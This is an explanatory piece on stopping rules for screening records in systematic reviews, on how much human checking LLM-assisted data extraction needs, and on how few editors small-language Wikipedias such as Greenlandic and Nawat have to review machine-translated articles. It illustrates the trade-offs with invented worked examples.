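A common rule is to stop screening after a long run of irrelevant records. *When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule in 35,000 simulated screenings with the program ASReview, using five reviews that people had already finished. In one review, a run of 3 per cent of all the records was always long enough to avoid missing a study, while another sometimes needed a run of 61 per cent. Reading a fixed share of the records worked no better, because finding every study required reading an average of 2.9 per cent of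 the records in one review and 76.9 per cent in another.

Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* that the long runs of irrelevant studies can occur when the ranking program gets stuck on one kind of relevant study. The reviewer then sees nothing relevant until the program finds another kind. A reviewer who stops during this gap, thinking no relevant studies remain, will miss the whole second group.

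A run of irrelevant records is also a poor guide to how many relevant ones remain. If 2 per cent of the unread records are relevant, 100 unread records contain two relevant studies and 5,000 contain 100. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) therefore proposes a test that accounts for the number of unread records. The reviewer stops following the ranking, reads a random sample of the unread records, and calculates how likely the sample's result would be if too many relevant studies remained.

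In the invented search for Drug X, 50 of the 1,000 records are relevant trials. After reading 400 records, the reviewer has found all 50 but doesn't know it. The reviewer wants to be 95 per cent sure of having at least 95 per cent of the relevant trials. Three missing trials would be too many, because 50 out of 53 is only 94 per cent. To make three missing trials implausible, the reviewer must draw 379 of the remaining 600 records without finding a trial. The reviewer therefore reads 779 records and avoids reading 221, even though the ranking worked very well.

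Callaghan and Müller-Hansen reported an average saving of 17 per cent on their test data. They also developed a quicker version, which treats records already read in ranked order as if they were a random sample. This should be conservative, because those records probably contain a higher proportion of relevant studies than the unread ones.

Repke and colleagues compared 15 stopping methods on 81 datasets. Only CMH, a statistical test, never stopped before reaching its target. But with a 95 per cent target, reviewers using it would have read about a third of the records they could have skipped. Rules that stop after a fixed run of irrelevant records found an average of 34 per cent of the relevant studies across the settings tested. Müller-Hansen helped to create CMH and also worked on the comparison, though the code is public. The comparison left out hybrid rules such as the SAFE procedure,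 which requires a minimum share of records as well as a run of irrelevant ones. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* used parts of that procedure in August 2026.

### Stopping when the answer is settled

All these methods aim to find a certain share of the relevant studies, but a doctor may care more about whether the missing studies would change the conclusion. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, tested a rule that stops when the conclusion looks secure. They tried it on 135 questions from reviews of medical tests, such as whether a test detects more than 75 per cent of people with a disease. After each relevant study, the method recalculates the estimate and its margin of error, and stops once the whole range lies on one side of the threshold.

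The rule reached the same decision as the full evidence on 92.6 per cent of the questions about detecting disease (all but ten of 135), after finding an average of 42 per cent of the relevant studies. It did so on 97 per cent of the questions about false alarms (all but four), after finding an average of 31 per cent of the relevant studies. Reviewers would have skipped roughly three quarters or more of the records. But recalculating after every study raises the risk of stopping because of a chance result.

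The same researchers include the cost of a wrong decision in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026). Their rule is the closest published match to the model for choosing checks. A reviewer continues as long as

chance that the next record has useful evidence × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading the record

The "value of knowing the truth" is how much better a decision would be, on average, if the people making it knew the answer. Suppose a team is 90 per cent sure that Drug X works and plans to recommend it. If the drug doesn't work, recommending it would be £100,000 worse than rejecting it. Knowing the truth is therefore worth 10 per cent of that, or £10,000. If the next record has one chance in 1,000 of containing useful evidence, reading it is worth at most £10, so the team should continue if reading it costs £1. Once the team is 99.5 per cent sure,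 the next record is worth at most 50p, so the team should stop.

Fletcher and Stevenson also tried the rule on patent searches, where a single earlier document can show that an invention isn't new. With a cautious setting, the simplest version of the rule required reading an average of 3.4 documents and led to the right decision 89 per cent of the time. A method designed to find a set share of the relevant documents required reading 2,148 and always led to the right decision. Fletcher and Stevenson's rule ranked higher because they had penalised reading heavily enough to outweigh the extra mistakes. Their methods also generally did best in the medical reviews, but reading a fixed number of records did better when the reviewer was willing to act on weak evidence.

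The calculation doesn't measure how much harm a wrong recommendation would do. A team that underestimates that harm will stop screening early and seem efficient. The team may also establish whether Drug X works and stop before finding the trials that report its side effects. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (2019) recommends deciding in advance how much error is acceptable, monitoring several stopping rules at once, and stopping only when every necessary part of the review has met its target.

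Readers often can't tell which stopping rule a team used. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) found 96 published reviews and similar studies in which software had excluded records that nobody had read. Of these, 57 didn't state the rule, and only seven of the 96 discussed the possible biases or limitations.

### Matching the check to the data

Li and colleagues propose three levels of human involvement in data extraction, based on how difficult each type of data is to extract and how much harm an error would do.

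| Type of data | Targets for the model | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Study information, such as authors, location and patients | Finds at least 80% of items, at least 90% of its answers right | Accepts answers unless the model reports low confidence |
| Study quality, such as how researchers randomised patients | Finds at least 85%, at least 95% right | Reads the passages the model found and decides unclear cases |
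| Statistical results | Finds at least 90%, at least 95% right | Checks the direction of the effect, the comparison and whether anything is missing |

They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini, all since replaced. With instructions written for each medical topic, the best model found 76 per cent of the statistical results and the worst found 38 per cent, so none met the target of 90 per cent. Newer models may meet it, but the guidelines should still be useful because a wrong result can distort a review's conclusion even if such mistakes become rare.

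Missing items made up 87.8 per cent of the errors. A checker who compares each number in the finished table with the paper will find none of these, because they are not in the table. The checker has to start with the paper, list the results it reports and look for each one in the table. Asking the models to review their own work raised the share of items found by only 1.8 percentage points on average.

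The guidelines are weakest on study information, which includes who took part in a trial. Li and colleagues consider errors in it fairly harmless because it mostly serves as background. But all the patients in the Drug X trial had frequent attacks, which limits whom the result applies to. A better rule would be to check any detail that limits the conclusion, whatever its category, as carefully as the result itself.

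Encyclopedia editors can use readership as a rough guide to how much harm an error could do. An error in an article with 1,000 readers a day reaches as many people in one day as an error in an article with three daily readers does in 11 months. But popular articles may already have more people watching them, so another check may be less likely to find anything. An editor who went only by page views would also never get to a little-read biography that falsely accuses its subject of a crime, even though the harm to that person can be severe.

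### Errors that are not in any claim

The migraine review can be misleading even if all 400 of its claims are correct, because it can still omit trials, present a false balance or have too narrow a scope. If the editor plans to spend all their time checking individual claims, they will have none left to look for these problems.

The editor can treat a search for missing evidence as a check in its own right. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the draft omits an important trial, the omission would do 40 units of harm, and an hour's search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. The search would remove 6 units of expected harm. Spending the hour on numerical checks, at five minutes each, would remove about 5.8. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how looking for one serious omission can be worth as much as checking a dozen numbers.

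Before reading the draft of a migraine review, an editor can write down the questions it should answer, which makes it easier to see what the draft leaves out. An editor who reads the draft first may accept its headings as the natural way to divide the subject.

Known studies can help editors test whether a search is complete. Repke and colleagues describe a method that hides relevant records among those waiting for screening and uses them to estimate how many relevant records the reviewer has found. An editor could adapt this by asking a specialist to list 15 important studies without seeing the draft, then checking whether the search found them. A search that missed 20 per cent of the relevant studies would find all 15 only about 3.5 per cent of the time if the 15 were a random selection. Specialists tend to name famous studies, though, so finding all 15 would be weaker evidence of completeness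 than this calculation implies.

False balance and poor scope are harder to test for. A colleague who disagrees with the author may be the best person to look for them, because they have a reason to notice what the author played down.

### When there are too few reviewers

Choosing carefully which claims to check can't make up for a severe shortage of editors. An editor with ten hours a week can check 120 claims. If somebody uses a translation program to add ten articles of 40 claims each week, the backlog grows by 280 claims a week, whatever order the editor works in.

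Greenlandic Wikipedia had this problem in an extreme form. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) records the decision to close it by the Language Committee, which approves new language editions of Wikipedia. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some contained faulty translations that could misrepresent the language, produced at first by experimental Greenlandic programs and later by tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator had to find and delete them.

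On 12 September 2025, the committee accepted the proposal to close the site and allowed any remaining text to move to the Wikimedia Incubator, where volunteers develop new editions. Besides machine text, it cited the lack of real users and an apparently negative attitude towards the project in Greenland. Even without the translations, the site would probably have had almost no editors. But adding bad text was easier than finding people who could correct it, and the risk of harm to the language became an argument for having no Greenlandic Wikipedia at all.

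Other small editions may be in similar trouble. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers working in four African languages estimated that between 40 and 60 per cent of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. If these estimates are even roughly right, a few volunteers cannot check every sentence.

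Editors could instead check a few claims from each article and return the whole article if one is wrong. Suppose half the claims in a translation are wrong and the editor catches 80 per cent of the errors in the claims checked. Five random checks will find at least one error 92 per cent of the time. If only 2 per cent of the claims are wrong, the editor will return the article about 8 per cent of the time. The editor spends 25 minutes on each article, and the person who submitted it makes the repairs. Limits on submissions, such as arXiv's monthly cap, also slow the growth of the queue. Both methods still require someone who can read the language.

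Nawat, a language spoken mainly in El Salvador, got its own Wikipedia in January 2026 after 16 years as an Incubator project. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the project had been dormant for years until a group revived it by mobilising the community and training people in the technical work. It is too early to know whether those people will stay, but the site started with a group of contributors, which Greenlandic Wikipedia never had.

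### Do editors who only check keep their skill?

A shortage of reviewers could also develop slowly. If AI systems do all the drafting and extraction, new editors may never learn how a trial report can mislead, and experienced ones may forget.

The evidence on whether practice matters is mixed. Experience helped radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions in one study, but in another it made little difference to how accurately people extracted data. People may therefore need little practice to copy numbers but a lot to judge an unusual case. Neither study followed people who had stopped doing the work and only checked it, so neither can show how fast skill fades.

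An editor can still estimate whether practice is worth the time. Suppose the editor of the migraine review spends a tenth of the day practising by extracting data from scratch. That leaves time for 90 numerical checks, which remove 43.2 units of harm if the editor catches 80 per cent of errors. Without practice, the editor could do 100 checks and would remove the same amount of harm by catching 72 per cent. Practice is therefore worth the time if the editor's catch rate would fall below 72 per cent without it.

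The practice can also serve as an audit. If the editor chooses papers at random and extracts the data before seeing the AI's version, the differences give an independent estimate of the AI's error rate. Checking those differences against the papers also shows the editor some of their own mistakes.
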